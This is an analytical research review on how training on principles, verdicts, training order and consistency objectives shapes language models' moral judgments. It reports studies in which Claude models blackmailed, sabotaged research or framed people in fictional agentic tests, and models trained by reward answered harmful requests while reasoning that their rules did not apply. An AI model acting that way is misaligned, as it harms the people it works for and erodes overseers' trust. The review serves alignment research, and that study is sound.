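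This argument shows a limit of the accuracy figures. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that a rater's verdict follows entirely from their judgments on P and Q, and so adds no information. But raters may notice something about a case that they cannot put into words. If three raters judged R directly, made independent errors, and were each right 72% of the time whether or not the assistant should tell, their majority would be right 80.9% of the time. That matches the conclusion-based average in the table and is far higher than the accuracy of either procedure when both premises are true.

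Whether people have such insight depends on the subject. An experienced nurse may sense that a disclosure would go badly before being able to say why. But a rater's immediate reaction to an unfamiliar group of people may be only prejudice, and settling that verdict first would force the principles to fit it.

### Which intended values favour which order

Each of the simplest repairs contradicts the same number of the raters' answers, so agreement with the raters alone can't determine which repair to choose. The developer has to decide whether the intended values lie mainly in what people think the assistant should do or in their reasons for thinking so.

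The premise-based procedure is better suited to a developer who wants the model to follow a written policy, explain its decisions and handle unfamiliar cases, because training then has to preserve the reasons as well as the verdicts. The case for it is stronger when many people judge each premise independently, the premises are often true, and the rule connecting them is well established. A policy on who may see medical records could meet these conditions.

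It is better to settle the verdicts first if the intended values consist mainly of verdicts that people hold firmly but for different reasons. An example is requests that people agree the model should refuse, especially where wrongly complying would do more damage than wrongly refusing. It is also better to start with the verdicts when the stated principles have exceptions that nobody has managed to list, because the verdicts may be the only record of those exceptions.

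A developer can also settle some reasons and leave others open. List uses the term "public agenda" for the set of propositions that a group decides together, and places the philosopher John Rawls between the two extremes. Rawls would include political reasons that people with different outlooks can share, and leave out deeper disagreements that don't need a public answer. In the disclosure case, two of the three raters accept that the person has a right to the information, but a majority rejects the claim that it comes from being a relative, and a majority also rejects the claim that it comes from having permission. The developer could settle that the person has the right and leave open where it comes from.

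## What happens when models are trained on principles rather than on verdicts?

When developers decide what a model should learn from, they face a choice similar to the one between voting on principles and voting on verdicts. Training on text that explains written principles resembles the premise-based procedure, while training on responses that people have approved resembles the conclusion-based one. For requests like the one the three raters judged, the first kind of data might include an explanation that people have a right to information about themselves unless sharing it would do serious harm. The second might include examples of an assistant giving one person a scan result and withholding another's.

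Training resembles committee voting only loosely, because neither kind of training derives a verdict by logic. A committee that accepts P, Q and the connecting rule has to accept R. Training a model on documents that state all three only makes some responses more probable, and the model may still refuse to tell. Training on verdicts also differs from a conclusion-based vote, because the model's next answer will depend partly on what it learned about why the earlier verdicts were right.

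Some methods combine principles and verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic proposed, Constitutional AI. A model drafts a response, a copy of it criticizes the draft against one principle drawn at random from a written list, and the model revises the draft. Developers then train a new model on the revisions. The principles shape the data, but the new model learns from responses. Because each critique uses a single principle, a privacy principle may shape one response and a helpfulness principle the next, and no step decides which should prevail when they conflict.

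### Right actions with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) directly compares several kinds of training data that Anthropic used to try to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In these tests, the model works as an agent and can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. Three tests gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

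The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, in all of which an assistant declined a chance to do wrong. This reduced the model's rate of wrongdoing only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still acted rightly in these responses, but it discussed ethics and values more. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

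| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Right actions with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

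Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the instruction they used changed the amount of reasoning, the values it appealed to and the quality of the plan all at once. In a published example from the set without the instruction, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system and explains that doing so would compromise its integrity. In an example generated with the instruction, the assistant lists several obligations and then plans to record the problem openly and object through proper channels. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the response itself, since the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking step for these datasets.

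### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table comes from conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces the ethical problem. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

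Training on this set worked as well as training on a set about 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the smaller set also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. It is very unlikely to have copied its verdict from the training examples, because advising a user about a power grid is so different from being tempted to blackmail an engineer. Training on close copies of a test seems to teach something narrower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

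The advice worked only after editing. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction to follow its constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section in view. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to the starting rate. The unedited answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably gave reasons too, so giving reasons cannot be the whole explanation. The rewriting may have helped by bringing the answers closer to the constitution, but it could also have made them clearer or changed what some of them recommended.

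### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the principles more directly. They trained models on synthetic documents that discussed Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material was about blackmail or the other tests. After a small amount of general chat training, the models' blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for models that had not seen the documents. These figures come from the blackmail test alone and from different models, so they are not comparable with those in the table. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than its wording.

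A trained model's behavior may still depend on how someone addresses it. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". These look like framing effects, although a model could take another name as an instruction to play a different character.

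The researchers' overall impression is that teaching principles can work better than training on demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. To see whether the benefits lasted, they put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. One had been trained only on general examples. The other three had been trained first on the constitutional documents, and then on general examples, examples focused on harmlessness, or answers to questions about the model's values. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. But no version was trained on the harmlessness examples or the answers about values without the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot show whether principles should come before or after examples, because the documents always came first.

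The tests also measure conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as Claude blackmailing engineers, whereas the three raters disagreed about what the assistant should do. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether the model's judgments were logically consistent, so training could eliminate blackmail without changing a model's contradictory answers about disclosure.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to contested values. Its models, trained on a constitution from the start of pretraining, ranked 16 values in better agreement with the constitution than chance. But the constitution implied an order for only 80 of the 120 possible pairs, and according to the paper, the 16 categories came from earlier research and fit the constitution imperfectly. Developers who want a particular answer for the other 40 pairs would have to supply it some other way.

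### Whether the reason behind a rule matters

A smaller experiment found little benefit from explaining rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three versions of a constitution. All three contained the same five rules: favour America, prefer certain cheeses, tell the truth, avoid causing harm and don't cheat on evaluations. The first version gave no reason for the rules. The second gave as the reason that the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from the one about America.

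The models learned these reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the second cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But they differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. The researchers then rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and all three came to answer them about equally often. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that their rules did not apply. One treated a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon".

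This resembles one way of repairing the raters' contradiction. The reward determined the verdict, and the models made their judgments consistent with it by keeping the rule against serious harm but classifying the case as not seriously harmful. A developer who checked only whether such a model still endorsed the rule would miss the change.

The result does not directly contradict Anthropic's, because Khursheed and colleagues varied the justification for the rules, whereas Anthropic varied how responses reasoned from values to an action. All three of the gpt-oss models also trained on examples that included reasoning about the constitution before the answer, so even the model given bare rules learned from examples of principles being applied. Khursheed and colleagues ran this training only once per constitution. Loyalty to a country is also an odd justification for honesty, and a more natural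 one might have had more effect.

### When the principles leave the verdict open

Developers are nonetheless relying more on general values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announces that the company's public description of how its models should behave is now organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

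According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and is exploring new ways to teach the values, but has not yet shared results. The company acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. The update therefore shows what OpenAI wants but provides little evidence of how training on values affects a model.

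The Model Spec includes a chain of command for conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. This works like a decision path ordered by importance, in which a boundary overrides any user instruction that conflicts with it. But ranking those who give instructions does not rank honesty against care when both bear on the same answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the five values often conflict. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

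Models can reach different verdicts from the same principle. He et al. adapted 56 rules from an Anthropic constitution and had five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Occasional errors could explain some of this, because five judges who each gave a stray answer 13% of the time would disagree about half the time. But for two rules, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations, and even five coin flips would disagree only 94% of the time. One of the two rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

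Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. The original rules asked which of two responses fitted a principle better, while the new versions required every response to satisfy it. It is hard to say, for example, whether a reply about a spreadsheet shows a desire for humanity's benefit. For the five most disputed rules, telling the judges how to interpret the text, such as narrowly or in light of its purpose, generally reduced disagreement, by an amount that depended on the rule and the instruction.

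Conflicts between principles add to the problem, because a developer who has settled on principles that conflict has still not determined the verdict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, and the study traced problems to contradictory principles as well as vague ones.

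Vague principles might be worth using despite this drawback if they helped people with different views agree. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on statements from two large public discussions, measuring ambiguity by asking raters whether each statement permitted or prohibited particular cases. More ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

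Improving a model's adherence to one principle can also weaken its adherence to another. For medical ethics, *MedConstBench* (2026) proposes choosing a constitution separately for each model. The developer picks a priority principle, excludes any constitution that lowers the model's score on any principle by more than 0.1, and uses the remaining one that most improves adherence to the priority principle. If none is better than having no constitution, the developer doesn't use one. This limits the loss on each measured principle, but the developer still has to decide which principle comes first.

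### Adding decided cases

Conversely, the same verdicts can fit different principles. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), two language models each tried to infer a set of principles from the same human choices between chatbot responses. One set focused on empathy and relationships, and the other on practical advice and managing the conversation. The two sets predicted held-out choices almost equally well, with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either one. Guessing would get about half right, so neither set explains the choices very well, and a better one might narrow the possibilities.

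Courts use both statutes and precedents, and some researchers recommend the same for models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that telling a model to be "just" leaves too much open, and developers should add human decisions on varied cases to show what each principle means. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tested a related idea in safety training and found that reinforcing reasoning from worked cases made models less harmful and less likely to refuse innocent requests. This agrees with Anthropic's impression that principles and examples work best together, but both studies concern safety and neither tests contested moral judgments.

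Developers can also use difficult cases to revise the principles. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which models from different companies apply a draft constitution to real conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool finds the ambiguous section and proposes a change for a person to review. Each approved change puts in writing a ruling that had been unstated. If reviewers also require later changes to fit earlier ones, the cases that happen to come up first could determine how the constitution treats the rest.

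## Does the order of training data change a model's values?

Developers rarely train a model on all their data at once. They may use one dataset to teach it to refuse dangerous requests and another to make it more helpful. For one common family of training methods, the order of the datasets makes no difference in theory, even if they conflict, and in practice its effects have often been small. The clearest exception involves the text used near the end of pretraining.

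### Why the order can cancel out

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* that, under ideal conditions, a model trained on several sources of preference data one after another ends up the same whatever the order. They wanted to estimate each source's contribution to a model without training a new model on every combination of sources, which would take 511 training runs for nine sources.

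The proof covers direct preference optimization and similar methods, which compare the model with a frozen copy, the reference model. We can express a model's preference between two responses as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean the two responses are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean the first is more likely. The loss, which training is designed to minimize, depends only on how far the model's log-odds have moved from the reference model's.

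In the procedure that Tamine and colleagues studied, the reference for each stage is the model that the previous stage produced. The argument then has three steps:

1. Because the loss depends only on the movement, the best movement depends on the source's data and not on where the model started.
2. Each source therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever came before it.
3. The final log-odds are the original log-odds plus the sum of these amounts, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

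Suppose one source adds 1.0 to the log-odds of telling someone a piece of information rather than withholding it, and another subtracts 0.4. A model that starts at 0 ends at 0.6 in either order, so it tells the person 65% of the time if those are the only two responses. The order matters only between the two sources, when the probability of telling is 73% if the model has trained on the source that adds 1.0 and 40% if it has trained on the other.

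The result depends on the developer updating the reference model. If the developer kept the original model as the reference throughout, the best model for the last source would be the original with only that source's change added. The log-odds would end at −0.4 or 1.0, depending on which source came last.

The proof also assumes that every stage reaches the exact optimum and that each source determines a single best change. A source does so only if it compares all possible responses to every prompt, directly or through a chain of comparisons. No real dataset does this, so a real model has to generalize from the prompts it has seen. When a source always prefers the same response, the loss in direct preference optimization also never reaches a minimum, because it keeps falling as the log-odds grow. Tamine and colleagues mainly used a variant, identity preference optimization, in which the optimal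 change is finite.

Even under these assumptions, the result applies to each prompt separately and does not make answers to different prompts consistent. Suppose each of the three raters in the disclosure example supplies one source. Two accept P (the person has a right to the information), two accept Q (telling them will seriously harm no one), and two reject R (the assistant should tell them). With identity preference optimization at the setting that Tamine and colleagues used, a source that always prefers one answer moves the log-odds by 5 towards that answer. A model that starts undecided therefore ends with log-odds of 5 for yes on P and Q, and 5 for no on R. It gives each of these answers more than 99% of the time, although they cannot all be true.

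All six orders of the raters produce the same inconsistent outcome. Under List's procedure, an agent that settles the same majority answers one at a time always reaches a consistent outcome, but which one it reaches depends on the order in which it settles them.

### A test with nine sources

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested how closely the result holds in practice. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by a language model, and divided it into nine sources by where the prompts came from. For each prompt, they treated the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They trained four models, from the SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 families, on groups of three, six and nine sources, using three different orders for each group.

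To compare two trained models, they measured the average difference in log-odds on 512 pairs of responses held out of training. They also trained each model on each group three times in the same order, changing only the random seed, to measure chance variation. Changing the order never made more than twice as much difference as changing the seed. Results were similar with direct preference optimization, which they tried on two models.

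A ratio of two could reflect a real order effect, because chance alone would give a ratio of about one. An average over 512 pairs could also hide large changes on a few disputed prompts.

The sources may not have conflicted enough to make this a hard test. They contained different prompts, but all the scores came from the same dataset, so they probably rewarded similar qualities. A harder test would use one source whose scores favor telling and another whose scores favor withholding in the same situations. Such a conflict makes no difference in theory, but in practice training seems most likely to depart from simple addition where later examples reverse earlier ones.

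Tamine and colleagues also compared training on the sources in sequence with training on them all mixed together, which is the closest equivalent to settling everything at once. In theory, if two equally large sources always prefer the same response, training in sequence moves the log-odds by 10, while training on the mixture moves them by 5. But on SmolLM, the smallest of the four models, the two procedures led to different preferred responses in only 1.3% to 3.0% of the test pairs. Mixing would not remove the raters' contradiction either, since in theory it would leave the model at about 1.7 in favour of yes on P and Q, and 1.7 in favour of no on R.

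### Objectives that conflict

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, chose some objectives that were more likely to conflict. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization on four pairs of objectives, in both orders, and updated the reference between stages as the proof requires. The pairs were:

- harmlessness and helpfulness in HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses
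- verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2, which rates responses on several qualities
- harmlessness and helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer
- instruction-following and honesty in UltraFeedback

Harmlessness training reversed much of a model's earlier gain from helpfulness training, mostly because the two objectives conflict and only a little because of their order. After helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the model had moved towards the preferred response in 66.1% of the helpfulness test pairs, where 50% means no overall change from the original model. Harmlessness training then reduced this to 55.4%. In the reverse order, harmlessness training first lowered the score to 38.1%, and helpfulness training had to make up that loss, so the final score was still only 57.8%.

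The table gives the final results for each objective. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs on which the model moved towards the preferred response. The margin is the average size of that movement, in log-odds multiplied by 0.3. The "sum" column adds an objective's margin after training on that objective alone to its margin after training only on the other objective in the pair. If the effects are additive, the final margin should equal this sum in both training orders.

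| Objective | Accuracy if first | Accuracy if second | Sum | Margin if first | Margin if second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 61.4% | 59.7% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 55.4% | 57.8% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Harmlessness (PKU) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
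| Helpfulness (PKU) | 57.4% | 58.7% | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Instruction-following | 87.8% | 87.9% | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| Honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

Changing the order shifted each objective's final accuracy by at most 3.8 points. Verbosity and coherence were the pair most sensitive to order, and each scored higher when trained second. Harmlessness scored slightly higher when trained first on both datasets. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each order was run only once and each objective had between 422 and 1,000 test pairs.

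The sums predict the final margins fairly well. Half of the 16 margins are within 10% of the sum, and none is more than 27% away. Addition therefore seems a reasonable approximation for an eight-billion-parameter model, even when the objectives conflict. However, the two parts of HH-RLHF did not directly contradict each other. Less than 1% of prompts appeared in both, and no pair of responses had opposite labels.

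Averages can also hide changes in individual judgments. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the model's preference for the better response grew in only 39% of the helpfulness pairs. It fell most on pairs where the model had been most confident, whereas with the two UltraFeedback objectives it grew most on such pairs. Bhandari and colleagues tracked these changes from one stage to the next but did not compare the two orders pair by pair, so two models with nearly the same final accuracy could have kept different judgments.

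### Protecting what came first

Bhandari and colleagues checked whether the second stage of training directly opposed what the model had learned in the first. In every case, the updates for the two objectives were almost at right angles, so neither directly reversed the other. But helpfulness fell sharply after harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, so a model can lose earlier learning even when the updates are almost at right angles overall.

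*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) imposes a more specific restriction, meant to protect earlier training. After the first stage, the method looks for directions in which the model's parameters can change with little effect on what it has just learned, and confines the second stage to those directions. This protects whatever behavior the first stage produced, whether or not the judgments behind it are consistent.

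The experiment tested the method on a Llama-3 model in both orders. A safety classifier measured the percentage of harmless responses to harmful requests, and another model judged how often responses were more helpful than a comparison answer.

| Training | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
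| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% | 57.9% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude from the similar averages that OrthAlign is robust to the training order. But each objective scored lower when it was trained first, helpfulness by 9.3 points and harmlessness by 4.6, although the method is meant to protect the first objective. A developer who cares more about one of the two would not consider these models equivalent.

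We should not expect the effects of the two stages to simply add up, because the first stage determines which changes the second can make. The tests also differ. Bhandari and colleagues measured the probabilities of fixed responses, while Lin and colleagues judged responses that the model wrote itself, where a small change in probability can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

It is unclear how much order matters for ordinary direct preference optimization on the same data. With helpfulness first, the average was 68.7%. With harmlessness first, *OrthAlign* reports an average of 64.4% in one table and 69.4% in another for what appears to be the same setup.

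Evidence from larger models is scarce. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), researchers ran the last two training stages of a 27-billion-parameter model in both orders. The two resulting models differed by 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread among three reruns of one order. The researchers conclude that the models are clearly different, but since they compared only one run of each order, they do not claim that the order caused the difference.

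They also found that the format of a test can change a model's result. One version of their model failed a preset standard on a social-bias test under eight of ten arrangements of the answer options and passed under the other two. A comparison of training orders could therefore be misleading if it used only one arrangement.

### Safety text at the end of pretraining

Order had a larger effect in an experiment on pretraining, which the addition proof does not cover. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained version of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on two 500-million-token blocks, one of filtered web text and one of safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

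One version of the model was trained on the safety text first, and another was trained on it last. Both then went through the same fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same direct preference optimization on UltraFeedback. The preference optimization was meant to improve responses in general, but it also made both versions refuse less often. The table gives the drop in refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

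| Test | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 points | 2.6 points |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 points | 25.2 points |
| XSTest | 50.7 points | 34.8 points |

Both versions were trained on the same text, so the difference comes from the order. When the safety text came first, the model lost about as many refusals as one trained only on web text, or more.

The effect of the safety text appeared only when the models were trained further after fine-tuning. In the study's main comparison, each model read a single block of either safety text or web text. After fine-tuning, the safety-text model refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the web-text model refused 89.5%. Preference optimization then lowered the safety-text model's rate by 24.0 points and the web-text model's by 32.2. The safety-text model also lost less when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to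 teach the models to find greatest common divisors. Both learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 6.1 points in the safety-text model and 16.9 in the web-text model.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of earlier training on how a model responds to later training, but later training may have changed both models equally from different starting points. The researchers recorded only whether the model's most probable response was a refusal, so weak and strong tendencies to refuse counted the same. If two models have log-odds of refusal of 1 and 3, both refuse. If later training subtracts 2 from each, the first complies and the second still refuses. The safety text may have made refusals firmer without making them more frequent.

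The content of the last block of pretraining data also mattered. Text about principles, including model specifications, discussions of AI alignment and surveys of people's values, did not consistently preserve refusals, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. Mathematical text did not help either, but synthetic educational text helped on some tests. The models in Anthropic's experiments, however, did benefit from documents about their constitution.

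Several findings limit what the experiment implies about values:

- The protected behavior was refusal in general. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were.
- Lu and colleagues looked for differences in stated values, personality and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). The models' sycophancy rankings changed with the scoring method, and the differences in values had no consistent direction.
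- The advantage of safety text over web text shrank as the preceding pretraining grew. It was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion.

The effect seems to shrink with the relative size of the last block, which fell from about 1% of the preceding training to about 0.01%. Reducing the block to 0.01% at the earliest checkpoint almost removed the effect there too. A developer of a much larger model might therefore need far more safety text at the end of pretraining to get a similar result, if the effect occurs at that scale.

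### How training differs from priority to the past

None of these results shows training following List's rule of priority to the past, under which later examples could never reverse a judgment the model had already accepted. Harmlessness accuracy in PKU-SafeRLHF stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training, but this doesn't show that the model was following the rule. Helpfulness training by itself raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%, so on average the later data supported the earlier judgments.

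When effects add up, the data source with the stronger effect prevails, whether it comes early or late. This is closer to ranking judgments by importance than by time. However, the strength of an effect depends on features of the data, such as how clearly the two responses differ, and may not match the importance the developer intended. For example, harmlessness training produced a margin of 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF but only 0.9 on HH-RLHF, with the same model and a similar number of examples.

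OrthAlign's results fit a rule that later data has more influence. The pretraining experiment is harder to classify because the later of two blocks of text had more influence but also reduced how many refusals the model lost in the next stage. Data can therefore weaken the effect of earlier data and also limit the effect of later data.

In List's procedure, an agent's accepted judgments and its dispositions on the remaining questions fully determine what it will accept next. In the pretraining experiment, however, the same further training led to different results although the two models had given similar answers after fine-tuning. A yes-or-no record of a model's judgments is therefore not enough to predict which ones it will keep.

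No published experiment appears to have varied the order in which a model is trained on moral judgments. These studies reordered broad objectives or kinds of text. None trained a model on logically connected judgments, such as P, Q and R, in different orders to see which ones it kept.

We can therefore only infer how training would treat a contradiction among moral judgments. This inference is harder because training on one question can change a model's answers to others. Bhandari and colleagues found that training on instruction-following alone raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, probably because the two objectives reward similar responses. In the same way, examples that teach a model to accept P and Q might make it more willing to tell the person before it has seen any example about R. But this would happen because the examples are similar, and the model could still learn from later examples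 to reject R while continuing to accept P and Q.

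## What does training for consistency do to a model's judgments?

Most of the training methods described so far score each response separately, so they can leave contradictions between answers. A few newer methods favour answers that are consistent with each other. These methods use few or no human labels for the questions at hand, so the judgments that remain after training depend largely on what the model already treats as plausible.

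### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It takes a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The model labels each claim true or false, and the researchers then fine-tune it on its own labels. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest score U:

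U = α × M − I

M stands for mutual predictability. For each claim, the algorithm shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the log probability that the model gives to this claim's label. M is the sum of these log probabilities, and it is high when the labels seem to follow a single pattern that the model recognizes. I is the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, based on simple rules that the researchers supply. For example, A cannot be better than B if B is better than A. The constant α sets the weight of M relative to I.

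There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim, which may be new or already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the other labels.
3. It repairs any contradictions.
4. It keeps the result if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the result with probability exp(Δ/T). T falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search, so the algorithm accepts fewer and fewer steps that lower the score.

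When two labels contradict each other, the algorithm tries every consistent combination of labels for that pair and adopts the one with the highest U if it improves on the current score. Older labels have no advantage over newer ones. Wen and colleagues designed the rule so that a correct new label could overturn earlier mistakes.

Contradictions have little effect on the score U. The researchers start with α at 50, where one contradictory pair lowers U about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 52% to 50%. This may explain why maximizing U alone left many contradictions and the algorithm needed a separate repair step.

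A faster version for large datasets repairs contradictions differently. In each group of logically connected claims, it keeps the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to fit. Decisions therefore follow a path ordered by confidence, which would protect the intended values only if the model were most confident about the judgments that matter most. But a small model's near-certain answers can change when different labels stand for yes and no.

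### Results and starting labels

The table compares Llama 3 models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with the same models fine-tuned on labels from outside. For Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, the outside labels came from one human annotator per pair, and the models were tested against the majority view of four annotators. For the other tasks, the outside labels were the correct answers.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM labels |
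|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% |

On Alpaca, the only one of these tasks that concerns values, ICM came closer to the majority view than training on individual annotators' labels did. Wen and colleagues also used the faster version to label which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with production-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code. None of these tests checked whether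 the assistant's moral judgments were consistent with one another.

Starting labels had a modest effect in the only test of them, which used TruthfulQA and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with all wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search later corrected many of them. However, when every claim started with a label, either random or from asking the model about each claim separately, the search often got stuck with poor labels. Starting from the model's separate answers is the closest equivalent to repairing its existing dispositions, so this failure matters for anyone who wants to use ICM for that.

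Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, and that people would still have to check whether the model interprets a written constitution as intended. A developer whose values depart from common opinion faces much the same problem.

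### Training on moral judgments

The closest test on moral questions is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applied ICM to four open models. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, each model's ICM labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

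Results on ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios, depended on the kind of question. Mistral-7B's agreement with human labels rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. ICM seems to work best where people's judgments form a pattern the model has already learned well.

ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its annotators disagreed, so these results mostly show that ICM can recover widely shared judgments. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether a model's judgments on connected principles and cases became consistent, or which judgments changed when they conflicted.

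They also tested 38 statements about human rights, each applied to 213 groups of people. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer for 12.0% of the statements on average, and ICM reduced this to 4.1%. The expected answer to each statement is the same for every group, so the correct labels are easy to predict from one another, and a model that starts out right about most groups will tend to correct the rest. This helps when the intended values allow no exceptions, but when they do, ICM could remove a justified exception along with the errors.

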